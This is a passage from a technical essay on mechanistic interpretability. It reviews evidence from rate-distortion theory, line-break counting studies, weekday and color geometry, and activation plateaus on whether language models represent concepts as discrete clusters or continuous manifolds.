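The experiments disagree because the best discrete code is barely better than the alternatives, so tiny rounding errors can change the answer. Abbott and Machta's formula shows that spacing the levels one standard deviation of noise apart, instead of infinitely close together, changes the information sent by about 10⁻¹⁷ bits far from the ends of the range. Even if a network were trained to maximize information, a difference that small could hardly affect what it learned.

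Economists have found a similar effect in decisions. *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems* (Matějka and Sims, 2011) considers someone who has to match an action to an uncertain quantity but can take in only a limited number of bits about it. In a broad class of cases, the best policy uses a discrete set of actions even though nothing in the goal or the initial uncertainty is discrete. *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2019) connects this to behavior that stays the same across repeated decisions. A shop might keep its price at $10 for months because its owner gives costs limited attention, even if changing the price is free. The result doesn't cover every case, since someone tracking a Gaussian quantity with squared-error losses faces the Gaussian problem above, where the best policy is continuous.

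### From limited capacity to discrete concepts

The argument that limited capacity makes concepts discrete requires several steps. The starting premise is that a network can carry only a limited amount of information about its input, and the first inference is that it has only a limited number of distinguishable states. The next step is to assume that training finds the most efficient way to use those states, and that the most efficient code is discrete. The last step is to identify the entries of that code with the network's concepts.

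*Is Information in the Brain Represented in Continuous or Discrete Form?* (Tee and Taylor, 2018) argues that the brain must almost surely use discrete representations. Its argument starts from the requirement that the brain transmit information reliably, and store and repeatedly retrieve it, despite noise. In a continuous code every real number is a different message, so any noise turns one message into another.

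They support this with a calculation. Suppose a signal has *M* possible amplitudes, each 2*d* from the next, and the noise has strength *N*₀. Tee and Taylor write the capacity of a channel with bandwidth *B* as

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + (*M*² − 1)*d*²/(3*N*₀))

The paper treats a continuous signal as the case where *M* becomes infinite and *d* becomes zero, sets infinity times zero equal to zero, and gets a capacity of zero. But infinity times zero has no fixed value. The capacity goes to zero only if the whole signal shrinks to zero. If the largest amplitude stays at *A* while the levels get closer together, (*M*² − 1)*d*² approaches *A*². With *A*² = 45*N*₀, the capacity in the paper's formula then approaches *B* log₂ 16, or 4*B*.

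Tee and Taylor also calculate that a continuous signal has a 100% chance of error. This is true if an error means failing to recover the exact real number, but a receiver can still recover a good approximation, as AM radios do. They reply that AM radio works because human hearing has limited precision, which they take to be a form of discreteness. Limited precision could equally come from noise, and a noisy measurement can still be continuous.

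The comparison of cassette tapes with CDs is more convincing. Each time someone copies a tape, the copy adds noise that later copies can't remove, so after 50 copies the noise variance is 50 times as large as after one. Digital copying can restore each 0 and 1 before passing it on. A system that copies information many times through noise therefore has a reason to use discrete states. A transformer has less reason to, because its residual stream carries information forward by addition and, apart from rounding, running the same model on the same text gives the same activations. Interference between features in superposition can act like noise, so discrete states may still help, but how much depends on the model and the concept.

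The step from limited information to a limited number of states fails in the Gaussian case. Set σ² = 1 and let the reconstruction be

*Y* = 0.75*X* + noise with variance 0.1875

The mutual information is 1 bit and the average squared error is 0.25, the lowest possible at that rate. Yet *Y* can take any value on the real line. A limit on mutual information restricts how well *Y* identifies *X*, but not how many values *Y* can take. A finite codebook restricts both. Codes for long blocks are finite lists, but the distribution of individual values in their reconstructions comes close to a continuous Gaussian. Mao and colleagues point out that no finite-rate code attains this optimum exactly, because a sequence of independent Gaussian values has infinite entropy per value.

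In *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks under an explicit limit of this kind. The networks compressed pictures of 1 to 50 black squares into noisy continuous values and then rebuilt the pictures. Training penalized both reconstruction error and any departure from a target capacity, which ranged from 50 to 5,000 nats (about 72 to 7,200 bits). A linear regression on the compressed values estimated how many squares each picture contained. Its error fell as capacity rose, following a power law, and averaged 1.71 squares at the highest capacity. For low-capacity networks, the estimates of large numbers were too low. So a capacity limit can make number estimates imprecise without reducing them to a few fixed categories. But the researchers chose a design with continuous internal values, so the experiment doesn't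 show which kind of code a network would learn if its design allowed either.

Limited capacity can also make behavior more random. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys models of agents that can use only a limited amount of information about their situation when they act. When this amount, called the rate, is very low, the agents choose more randomly among their actions, and as it rises they gradually approach the best policy.

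Training a language model doesn't usually involve a limit like this. The standard objective rewards accurate next-token predictions and doesn't penalize the number of bits an activation carries about the text. The Llama-sized activation described earlier has 65,536 bits of storage, while specifying the day of the week takes 2.8 bits. Limits on size and training time may still favor compact representations, but that pressure is much weaker than a requirement to minimize *R* at a chosen *D*. Researchers can impose discreteness directly by training a network with a finite codebook, but that discreteness comes from the design and is little evidence about what other networks do.

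### The choice of error measure

An optimal discrete code may not match the categories an overseer has in mind, because its boundaries depend on how error is measured. Suppose requests are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in degree of harm, and a model refuses everything above 8. The two-value code that reconstructs the degree of harm with the least squared error splits the range at 5 and reconstructs the halves as 2.5 and 7.5. This groups requests at 6 and 9 together, although the model answers the first and refuses the second. The best code for predicting refusals splits the range at 8 and makes no errors.

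*Rate Distortion For Model Compression* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compresses a neural network's weights and defines distortion as the resulting change in the network's output. Under this definition, a large change to an unimportant weight can count as less distortion than a small change to an important one. The paper compresses only weights, but any description of an activation also requires choosing how to measure distortion.

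A code that minimizes squared error favors the quantities that vary most. Cover and Thomas show that the best code for several independent Gaussian quantities gives no bits to any whose variance falls below a threshold. With variances of 16, 4 and 0.5 and a threshold of 1, the quantities get 2 bits, 1 bit and none. The code would leave out the third quantity even if it determined whether the model refused. Language models have this imbalance, since a few massive values can account for nearly all the variance in a layer. A color vocabulary also depends on which errors count, in this case which confusions between shades matter to its speakers.

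### What the theory predicts about networks

The theory's firmest prediction is that if a network represents several independent continuous quantities, a short list cannot describe them accurately when each entry stands for a complete combination of their values. An accurate description needs a list that grows exponentially with the number of quantities, units that combine, or units whose strengths carry some of the information. This holds however the network arranges its activations, because it follows from the number of distinguishable combinations.

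The theory also predicts discrete layouts in networks that have to send as much information as possible through a channel with bounded signals and substantial noise. Researchers could test this by training networks with such a bottleneck and varying the noise. Separate clusters should be easiest to find when the noise is high, and should multiply and merge as it falls. The prediction would change if the bottleneck's signals lay on a circle with the same noise everywhere, because spreading them evenly around the circle would then be an optimum.

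Rate-distortion theory makes no definite prediction about whether an ordinary language model represents a concept such as harm as clusters or as a curve. A prediction would require knowing how often each degree or kind of harm occurs, which errors affect the model's later computations, how much interference those computations can withstand, and how strongly training favors saving bits. The capacity argument shows only that a limit exists, which is compatible with both clusters and curves.

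## Evidence that concepts lie on curves and surfaces

Researchers have to look inside a trained language model to find out whether it represents a quantity as clusters or as a curve. They have traced one case from the first layer to the output: how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line of text. The model represents its running count of characters on a curve and computes with that curve. Models also arrange weekdays, colors and temperatures in smooth shapes, but there is less evidence that the points between known values mean anything. For weekdays, most of the evidence suggests that they don't.

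### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, and a model continuing such a text should output a line break when the next word won't fit. People can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only tokens, which aren't labeled with their length. Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

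In one example, a line holds up to 50 characters, the current line has 42 so far, and the next word should be "aluminum". With its space and period, the word takes up ten characters and only eight remain, so the model should break the line. The word "tin" would fit. The model has to combine the character count, the line width and the length of a word it hasn't output yet.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran principal component analysis on the 150 averages. It took six components to capture 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages wind around in something like a helix, and in the next three they follow a more complicated twist. A linear regression on the activations after layer 1 still explains 98.5% of the variance in the count (R² = 0.985). Regression can work well on such a shape because the count can increase steadily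 along one direction even as the curve winds through others, like height on a spiral staircase.

A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps 150 counts distinguishable while the activations stay about the same length. On a straight line, the activation for 150 would have to be huge compared with the one for 1 to keep 41 and 42 far enough apart to withstand noise. Giving each count its own direction, at right angles to all the others, would take 150 dimensions.

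The curve also lets the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head is the part of a transformer layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. It multiplies the current activation by one matrix to produce a query and each earlier activation by another to produce a key. It then takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. In Haiku, the activations at line breaks contain a second curve, which represents the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found *boundary heads*, which rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The rotation raises the highest cosine similarities between the count and width probes from about 0.25 to nearly 1, where 0 means at right angles and 1 means the same direction.

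A circle shows why a rotation helps. If count *i* is at angle *ai* and width *k* is at angle *ak*, turning the count by a further *aε* makes their dot product cos(*a*(*k* − *i* − *ε*)), which peaks when exactly *ε* characters remain. So the head attends most to the previous line break when the current line is about to end, whatever the line width. On a straight line, the dot product would only multiply the two numbers, and their product doesn't peak at any particular distance.

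The output of one boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain, because it is similar at some very different distances, such as 5 and 17 characters from the end. Combining several heads with different offsets distinguishes these distances. Their summed output traces a curve as the number of characters remaining changes, and two components capture 92% of its variance.

About 90% of the way through the model, the decision whether to break the line becomes linear. The characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. On a graph with one quantity on each axis, all the cases where the word is too long fall on one side of a diagonal line. A flat boundary computed from average activations had an AUC of 0.91 on real text, which means it would correctly rank a randomly chosen position where a line break belongs against one where it doesn't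 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's guesses about the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the model. When they removed the count's subspace from an early layer, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, they replaced the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions that contain the curve changed whether the model broke the line.

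They also used the account to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", a marker in files that list code changes, so they expected that inserting it into the aluminum example would disrupt the count. It did, and the heads split their attention between the marker and the previous line break. Most of the 180 two-character insertions had only a moderate effect. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, and few interpretability results reach the highest, which is correctly predicting new cases.

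The activations for neighboring counts probably overlap along the curve instead of forming 150 separate clusters. A probe that chose among the 150 counts had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 5 characters, whereas a good probe should easily tell 41 from 42 if the clusters were well separated. The count's layout is therefore continuous, even though the count takes only discrete values.

### The same computation as features

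Gurnee and colleagues first found the count through ten features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each feature responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. For most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. Activations rebuilt from the ten features alone follow the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Describing the first feature as strong and the second as weak gives the same information as placing the count a little past the first feature on the curve.

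The comparison with the line width can also be described in two ways, as a single rotation of a curve or as a long list of weights linking every count feature to every width feature. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the list makes a simple operation look complicated, which they call a "complexity tax". Even so, they found the curve by way of the features. They had first tried to work out the mechanism with probes alone and made little progress, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly. The geometric description is simpler once somebody knows which variable to look for, which seriously limits its use for concepts less tidy than a character count.

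### Counting in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated part of the study on open-weight models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and looked for the layer where a linear probe best predicted the count.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance of the averages in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
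| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

The count appears later than in Haiku, is less accurate, and mostly fits in three dimensions instead of six. Model size isn't the main factor, since Pythia-410m correctly predicted 63.8% of line breaks while the larger GPT-2-XL predicted only 19.7%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the difference comes from how much formatted text was in each model's training data.

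Those earlier results are correlational, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested the causal role of a similar helix at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three dimensions containing the helix sharply increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

They then fine-tuned the model to bring its activations closer to a perfect helix, without training it on where line breaks belong. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on line breaks. But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Most of the improvement must have come through other dimensions, so the helix only partly explains how Llama places line breaks.

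Results for other ordered quantities are mixed. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) studied four kinds of text in two Gemma models and a Qwen model. For the depth of nested brackets and the column of a table, one component captured over 90% of the variance among the averages. Indentation in code needed two or three components, and the size of numbers (ones, tens, hundreds and so on) needed four or five, with the averages for number size following no clear order.

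The bracket result is weaker evidence for a curve than it looks. In the smaller Gemma model, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, and only depth 0 points in a clearly different one. Two clusters, one for text outside all brackets and one for text inside them, could produce a similar figure.

### Weekdays, colors and temperatures

The best-known shape is a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) reported that language models represent the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and the months likewise. No single direction can represent a circle, because the strength along any one direction rises and then falls as you move around it.

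In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) extended this to other concepts at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They put 150 temperatures into sentences such as "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and did the same with ages, years and about 900 color codes. Principal component analysis showed temperatures and ages along a line, years along a helix and days around a circle. Colors formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a second dimension. In each case, nearby points had similar meanings.

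To test whether these shapes affect the output, they averaged the activations for neighboring values and moved in small steps from one average to the next. After each step, they recorded the probabilities of relevant words, such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" for temperature. The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order.

The path an activation takes between two values of a concept affects the model's output along the way. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked the same Llama model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and fitted a smooth loop through the average activations for the seven days at layer 28. Moving along the loop shifted probability from each day to the next, while moving straight across it made probability jump between days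 that aren't adjacent. For some concepts, the straight path also briefly made unrelated words more likely than any of the concept's values.

A shape can affect a model's output without being the one the model uses for a given calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht et al., 2026) found that Llama answers questions about months by ordinary addition. For "four months after June", it adds 6 and 4 to get 10. To do this, it uses circles for remainders after division by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than a circle of twelve months. On Todd and colleagues' test set, Llama answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less but only 36.3% of questions overall, which would be unlikely if it simply moved around a circle of months.

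### Why similar values end up close together

Modell and colleagues, in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), propose that cosine similarity between activations encodes how far apart two values of a concept are. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 × (their cosine similarity). If values a small distance *d* apart have a similarity of about 1 − *cd*², for some constant *c*, then their activations are about √(2*c*) × *d* apart. Adding up many small steps gives a length along the curve of activations that is proportional to the distance between the values.

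When concepts lie on a curve, the straight-line distance between two of them isn't proportional to the number of steps separating them. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighboring days are 0.87 apart in a straight line, while Monday and Thursday are 1.95 apart, which is only 2.2 times as far. Along the circle, Thursday is exactly three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is. Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared a model's activations with its outputs. Distances along the curve of activations correlated with distances along a curve of output probabilities at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for ages, compared with 0.89 and 0.36 for straight-line distances.

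Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* explains where these similarities come from. Months close together in the calendar tend to appear in similar contexts, and training rewards a model for capturing such regularities. Karkada and colleagues, in *Symmetry in Language Statistics Shapes the Geometry of Model Representations* (2026), explain why the result is a circle. They point to a symmetry in the text: how closely two months are associated depends on the interval between them, not on which months they are.

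Suppose the activations for the seven weekdays have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6 for neighboring days, 0.2 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart. Every day then has the same pattern of similarities to the days before and after it. Whenever similarities have this symmetry, the principal components are sine and cosine waves around the week. In this example, the pair of waves that complete one cycle per week captures 75% of the variance, and plotting the days on that pair puts them in order around a perfect circle.

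A position on a curve is not enough to represent some concepts. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum et al., 2025) studies *feature fields*, where a network represents a whole function over a space, such as a probability for every place an object might be.

### Shapes that prompts and methods can create

The weekday calculation produced a circle from seven separate points, so a smooth curve drawn through averages is weak evidence for a continuous layout.

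Bhalla and colleagues describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and "partly hope". Their 150 temperature prompts are identical except for the number, so most of the variation among the activations has to come from temperature, and an ordered line isn't very surprising. The line-breaking studies are less open to this objection because they used varied prose and web documents, in which the subject, vocabulary and grammar changed along with the count.

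Principal component analysis can also produce arcs. If similarity fades steadily with distance along a range from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1, the first two components often look like cos(π*t*) and cos(2π*t*). Because cos(2π*t*) = 2cos²(π*t*) − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Almost any ordered list whose neighbors resemble each other will produce an arc like this, whether or not the model uses positions along the arc. Points that lie on a straight line will stay on one, however, since the method only rotates the data and drops some dimensions.

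Gurnee and colleagues derived the ripples in Haiku's curve in a similar way. They started with points on a circle, each similar only to its neighbors, reduced them from 150 dimensions to five, and got the same kind of ripple. They use this to explain why an efficient model would have such a curve. The result is also a reason not to read much into the ripples themselves.

The same worry applies to the helix in open models. In the three strongest models for which Sinii and Balagansky fitted a period, the helix completed one turn about every 155 characters, and the lines of text were 150 characters long. The curve may simply make about one turn over whatever range the researchers choose. Repeating the fit at several line widths would show whether it does.

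The interventions on Haiku and Llama best address this doubt. If the arc were only an artifact of the plot, removing the count's dimensions would have affected the output no more than removing a random subspace. Instead, it specifically damaged line breaking in both models, so the models use information in that subspace. The boundary heads are evidence for the curve itself, because their rotation works only if the counts lie on one.

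Averages can also hide how individual activations are distributed. Bassi and Tomar point out that averages may line up neatly even when the tokens being averaged fall into several unrelated groups. For the character count, Todd and colleagues checked individual tokens and found that an ideal helix captured 69% of the variance in dimensions chosen to reveal the count. It would capture a smaller share of the variance in the full activations.

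### Between Monday and Tuesday

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for activations in the gaps between weekdays. They collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in the name of a day, used a minority to fit the weekday plane, and tested on the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations formed seven clusters with few activations between them. Changing the preceding text shifted all seven clusters together but didn't rotate them around the circle.

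Time of day did little to fill the gaps between weekdays, even though 11 p.m. on Monday is nearly Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had found that early times moved a day's activation toward the previous day and late times toward the next. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation from time of day lay outside the weekday plane.

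They also steered the model on texts that end just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving halfway to the next day along the circle hardly changed the predicted hour. An equally large move outside the weekday plane, in a direction taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours, so Llama represents the time of day outside that plane.

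Steering between days seems to have looked smooth in the earlier experiments largely because of the layer at which it was done. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the circle at layer 2, the output changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. At layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened, the output changed more smoothly. Only four layers follow layer 28, and a transformer's last operation turns activations into probabilities with a smooth function. We would therefore expect smooth changes near the output even if earlier layers treat the days as separate states.

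For weekdays, then, the values and the layout are both discrete, and the effect depends on the layer. The circular order is still real.

### Graded beliefs about separate values

A discrete concept can also look continuous because the model is uncertain about it. For example, after reading two ambiguous words, a model may assign a probability of 0.7 to the text being French. If activations encode such probabilities, they will vary smoothly even though the concept has only two values, French and not French.

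Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that discrete concepts *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on generate all text. Under certain conditions, the activation **f**(*x*) that the model uses to predict the next token is then approximately

**f**(*x*) ≈ **A** [log *P*(*z*₁ | *x*); log *P*(*z*₂ | *x*); …] + **b**

The brackets contain the log probability of every value of every concept, given the text *x*. The matrix **A** mixes these numbers, and **b** is a constant offset.

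For a single concept, French or not French, there are two logarithms. Suppose that **A** simply puts them on two separate axes:

| *P*(French) | log *P*(French) | log *P*(not French) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −4.61 | 4.60 |

The three points lie on a bent curve that continues smoothly through every other probability. Position along the curve shows how certain the model is that a text is French, though a researcher who plotted activations from many texts might mistake it for a scale of how French each text is, perhaps with mixed-language documents in the middle. The midpoint of the straight line between the first and last points has coordinates −0.35 and −2.65, which correspond to probabilities of 0.70 and 0.07. These don't add up to 1, so the midpoint matches no possible belief. Steering along a straight line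 can therefore leave the curve even when the concept has only two values.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the whole example, because it assumes that the text leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts. At a probability of 0.99 the remaining uncertainty is 0.08 bits, but at 0.7 it is 0.88 bits and at 0.5 it is a full bit. The theorem therefore guarantees least at the intermediate points, which make the representation look continuous. It also assumes that concepts are discrete, so it can't be evidence that a model's concepts are. Liu and colleagues do have some experimental support for the theory. Units that they extracted using it correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8 with separate estimates of the log-probabilities, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for sparse autoencoders.

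A model's belief can be about a continuous quantity, such as the average of a distribution. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines activations for distributions with averages from 300 to 700. Steering along a curve fitted to these activations kept the model's predictions much closer to distributions of the right form than steering in a straight line did. Points partway along the curve represent distributions with intermediate averages.

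Gupta and colleagues directly tested whether graded belief fills the gaps between weekdays on the circle, using sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Uncertainty mostly changed an activation's distance from the center, along the line for one day, rather than moving it to a point between the two days. Graded belief may explain why a weekday's representation varies in strength, but it doesn't make the circle continuous.

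Gurnee and colleagues didn't study how Haiku handles uncertainty about the character count, so that question is open. It may not matter much for neighboring values. No line has 41.5 characters, so a point between 41 and 42 almost certainly means that the count is one or the other.

It matters more for temperature, where smooth changes from "cold" to "warm" fit both explanations. An experiment could compare "It's 50 degrees outside" with "It's either 30 or 70 degrees outside." If the model represents temperature as a position on a curve, the first sentence should land near the middle of the curve and the second might land off it. If the model represents only its confidence in "cold" and "warm", both sentences could land in the same place.

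## Evidence that later layers pull activations into separate regions

When researchers move an activation from its value on one prompt toward its value on an unrelated prompt, the model's output usually stays nearly the same for a while, changes quickly, and then stays nearly the same again. The flat stretches, called *activation plateaus*, are the main evidence that later layers pull activations into separate regions. This would make an activation's effect on the output discrete even if there were no gaps in how the activations are laid out.

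### Plateaus between unrelated prompts

In one test from *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used two prompts that began "The house at the end of the street was", the first ending with "very" and the second with "in". They recorded the activation at the last token after the first layer, which gave *A* for the first prompt and *B* for the second. They then ran the first prompt with *A* replaced by each of 50 points on the straight line from *A* to *B*, and measured how far the last layer's activation moved. In the small model Qwen2-0.5B, the last layer's activation hardly changed from point to point near either end of the line, but changed sharply in between.

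They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. The jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. In untrained models the change was close to a straight line, so the jumps come from training and not just from the transformer architecture.

For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was also close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues take this as a sign that both activations lie in one *stable region*. They scaled every curve to end at 1, so a straight curve shows that the change was gradual but doesn't show that it was small. We would expect gradual change inside a region if the region contained a graded quantity.

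Many of these regions may separate words more than meanings. In Qwen2-0.5B, the pairs with the gentlest curves all had the same last token, while the pairs with the steepest curves had different last tokens. After a single layer, an activation probably still mostly reflects its own token. Janiak and colleagues still found a jump, though a smoother one, when they interpolated after layer 7 of a larger Qwen model. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

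### How layers build up a step

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, interpolated between prompts in GPT-2 Large and recorded the result at every later layer. Each layer made the plateaus slightly flatter and the boundary between them sharper. The size of this effect depended mostly on the number of layers between the interpolation and the measurement, although early layers contributed more than late ones.

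A simple formula shows how small effects add up. Suppose a point lies a fraction *t* of the way from *A* to *B*, and each layer moves it to 3*t*² − 2*t*³. A point that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03 over five layers. By symmetry, a point that starts at 0.6 ends at 0.97. Each layer moves either point by less than 0.1, but five layers together bring it close to *A* or *B*.

Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feedforward part that processes each token's activation separately. The plateaus changed little when Shinkle and Heimersheim held the attention outputs constant during the interpolation, but vanished when they held the feedforward outputs constant. Some pairs of prompts showed no plateau even without these interventions.

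### Why superposition would need error correction

Plateaus would help a network that uses superposition, because its features interfere with one another. Suppose 50 features are active with strength 1, and each overlaps the cooking direction by 0.02 with a random sign. The false reading for cooking is then typically about 0.02 × √50 ≈ 0.14, even if the text has nothing to do with food. A layer that computes with this reading passes the error on, and the next layer adds its own. Hänni and colleagues argued in a 2024 theoretical paper that a network computing with features in superposition has to remove this noise while keeping the real signals.

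One way to do that is to put a threshold on each feature, so that a reading of 0.14 becomes zero and a reading of 1 is kept. The network then responds differently to pushes of equal length, depending on their direction. A push of length 1 along the cooking direction gives a reading of 1. A push of the same length split evenly between cooking and a feature at right angles to it gives a reading of 0.71 on each. With a threshold of 0.8, only the first push produces a nonzero reading.

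Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this difference. They took an activation **a** from layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and rotated it toward a direction **d** without changing its length:

**a**(*α*) = cos(*α*) **a** + sin(*α*) ‖**a**‖ **d**

Here *α* is the angle of rotation, ‖**a**‖ is the length of the activation, and **d** is a unit vector perpendicular to **a**. Keeping the length fixed separates the effect of direction from that of size. At each angle, they measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer had moved, and took the median over 30 short web texts. The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest angle at which this movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two peak movements.

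They then rotated activations toward mixtures of two directions, **d**(*φ*) = cos(*φ*) **d**₁ + sin(*φ*) **d**₂, and fitted an exponent *p* to the plateau-breaking angles:

(sin *α*(*φ*) cos *φ* / sin *α*₁)^*p* + (sin *α*(*φ*) sin *φ* / sin *α*₂)^*p* = 1

The angles *α*₁ and *α*₂ are the ones that break the plateau along each pure direction. For two equally sensitive directions and an even mixture (*φ* = 45°), the equation simplifies to

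sin *α* = 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) × sin *α*₁

With *p* = 2, the mixture breaks the plateau at the same angle as the pure directions, so neither pure direction is privileged. With *p* = 3, the mixture needs a push 12% larger. If each direction had its own independent threshold, *p* would be infinite and the mixture would need a push 41% larger.

| Directions | Median *p* | Extra push for an even mixture |
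|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts (contrastive) | 2.30 | 5% |
| Sparse autoencoder atoms | 2.19 | 3% |
| Directions found by searching for large effects (MELBO) | 2.16 | 3% |
| Principal components | 1.97 | about 0 |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.02 | about 0 |
| Random | 2.02 | about 0 |

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made 33 contrastive directions by subtracting average activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The directions represented natural languages, programming languages, and properties such as gender and sentiment. Directions made from randomly paired texts are the strictest control, because they are also averages of differences between real activations and lack only a shared concept. The contrastive result also held, with medians between 2.11 and 2.50, in five other models and with many changes to the layers,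 thresholds and measures.

The effect is consistent but small, since a 5% larger push is much closer to what would be expected with no privilege than with independent thresholds. Imprecise directions may partly explain why the effect is so small. In a toy network with known features, *p* was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The true features of a language model could therefore have a higher *p* than the measured directions, but nobody knows those features well enough to check.

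An exponent above 2 matters because *p* = 2 could not single out the features. With *p* = 2, the response depends on a weighted sum of squares, Σ *wᵢ*(**f***ᵢ* · **v**)², where **v** is the push and the **f***ᵢ* are feature directions. In 4,096 dimensions, this sum has at most 4,096 independent sensitivities, however many features go into it. If these are all equal, every direction gets the same response, and if they differ, mixtures of the most sensitive features get a stronger response than the least sensitive feature does.

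A high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature, though. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest *p* and found ones that didn't otherwise behave like features. Plateaus may also have causes other than error correction in superposition. Most small variations in activations should barely change the output of a model that predicts text well. Or the later layers might return activations to the curve or surface where natural ones lie, in which case plateaus and manifolds would be parts of the same mechanism.

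### Basins around natural activations

Plateaus don't surround every point in activation space. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder atoms and found that these lacked plateaus like those around real activations (*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, 2024).

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) mapped this difference with circular probes in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They drew a circle through a natural activation, centered on the origin so that every point had the same length, and passed the points through several layers. At each point they measured the *speed*, which is how far the output moves for a small change in angle. The layers draw neighboring points together where the speed is low and spread them apart where it is high. A basin is a stretch of low speed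 between two stretches of high speed.

They also drew circles through two natural activations from different texts. The speed was low near each activation and peaked between them, a pattern they call a velocity barrier. For comparison, they made synthetic activations, either by sampling from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural activations or by taking each coordinate from a different natural activation. Two synthetic activations usually shared a single basin, with no barrier between them. Barrier height separated natural from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996 across Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the earlier line-break test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

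The Gaussian points have the same mean and covariance as natural activations, so the barrier must depend on finer detail in where natural activations lie. The difference was not visible after a single layer, which fits the gradual build-up in GPT-2. The lengths of activations suggest a similar correction. At many layers, synthetic activations shrank while natural ones grew, but the synthetic activations' growth moved closer to the natural pattern as they passed through more layers.

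Barriers between random activations don't show that a single concept takes separate values, because activations from random positions in unrelated documents differ in their tokens, topics and grammar all at once. A barrier between activations from a legal text and a recipe doesn't mean there is one between activations for 40 and 41 degrees. Finlayson and colleagues, who call their work "largely exploratory", expect that very similar activations, such as those for one token in slightly different contexts, may lie on a low-dimensional manifold.

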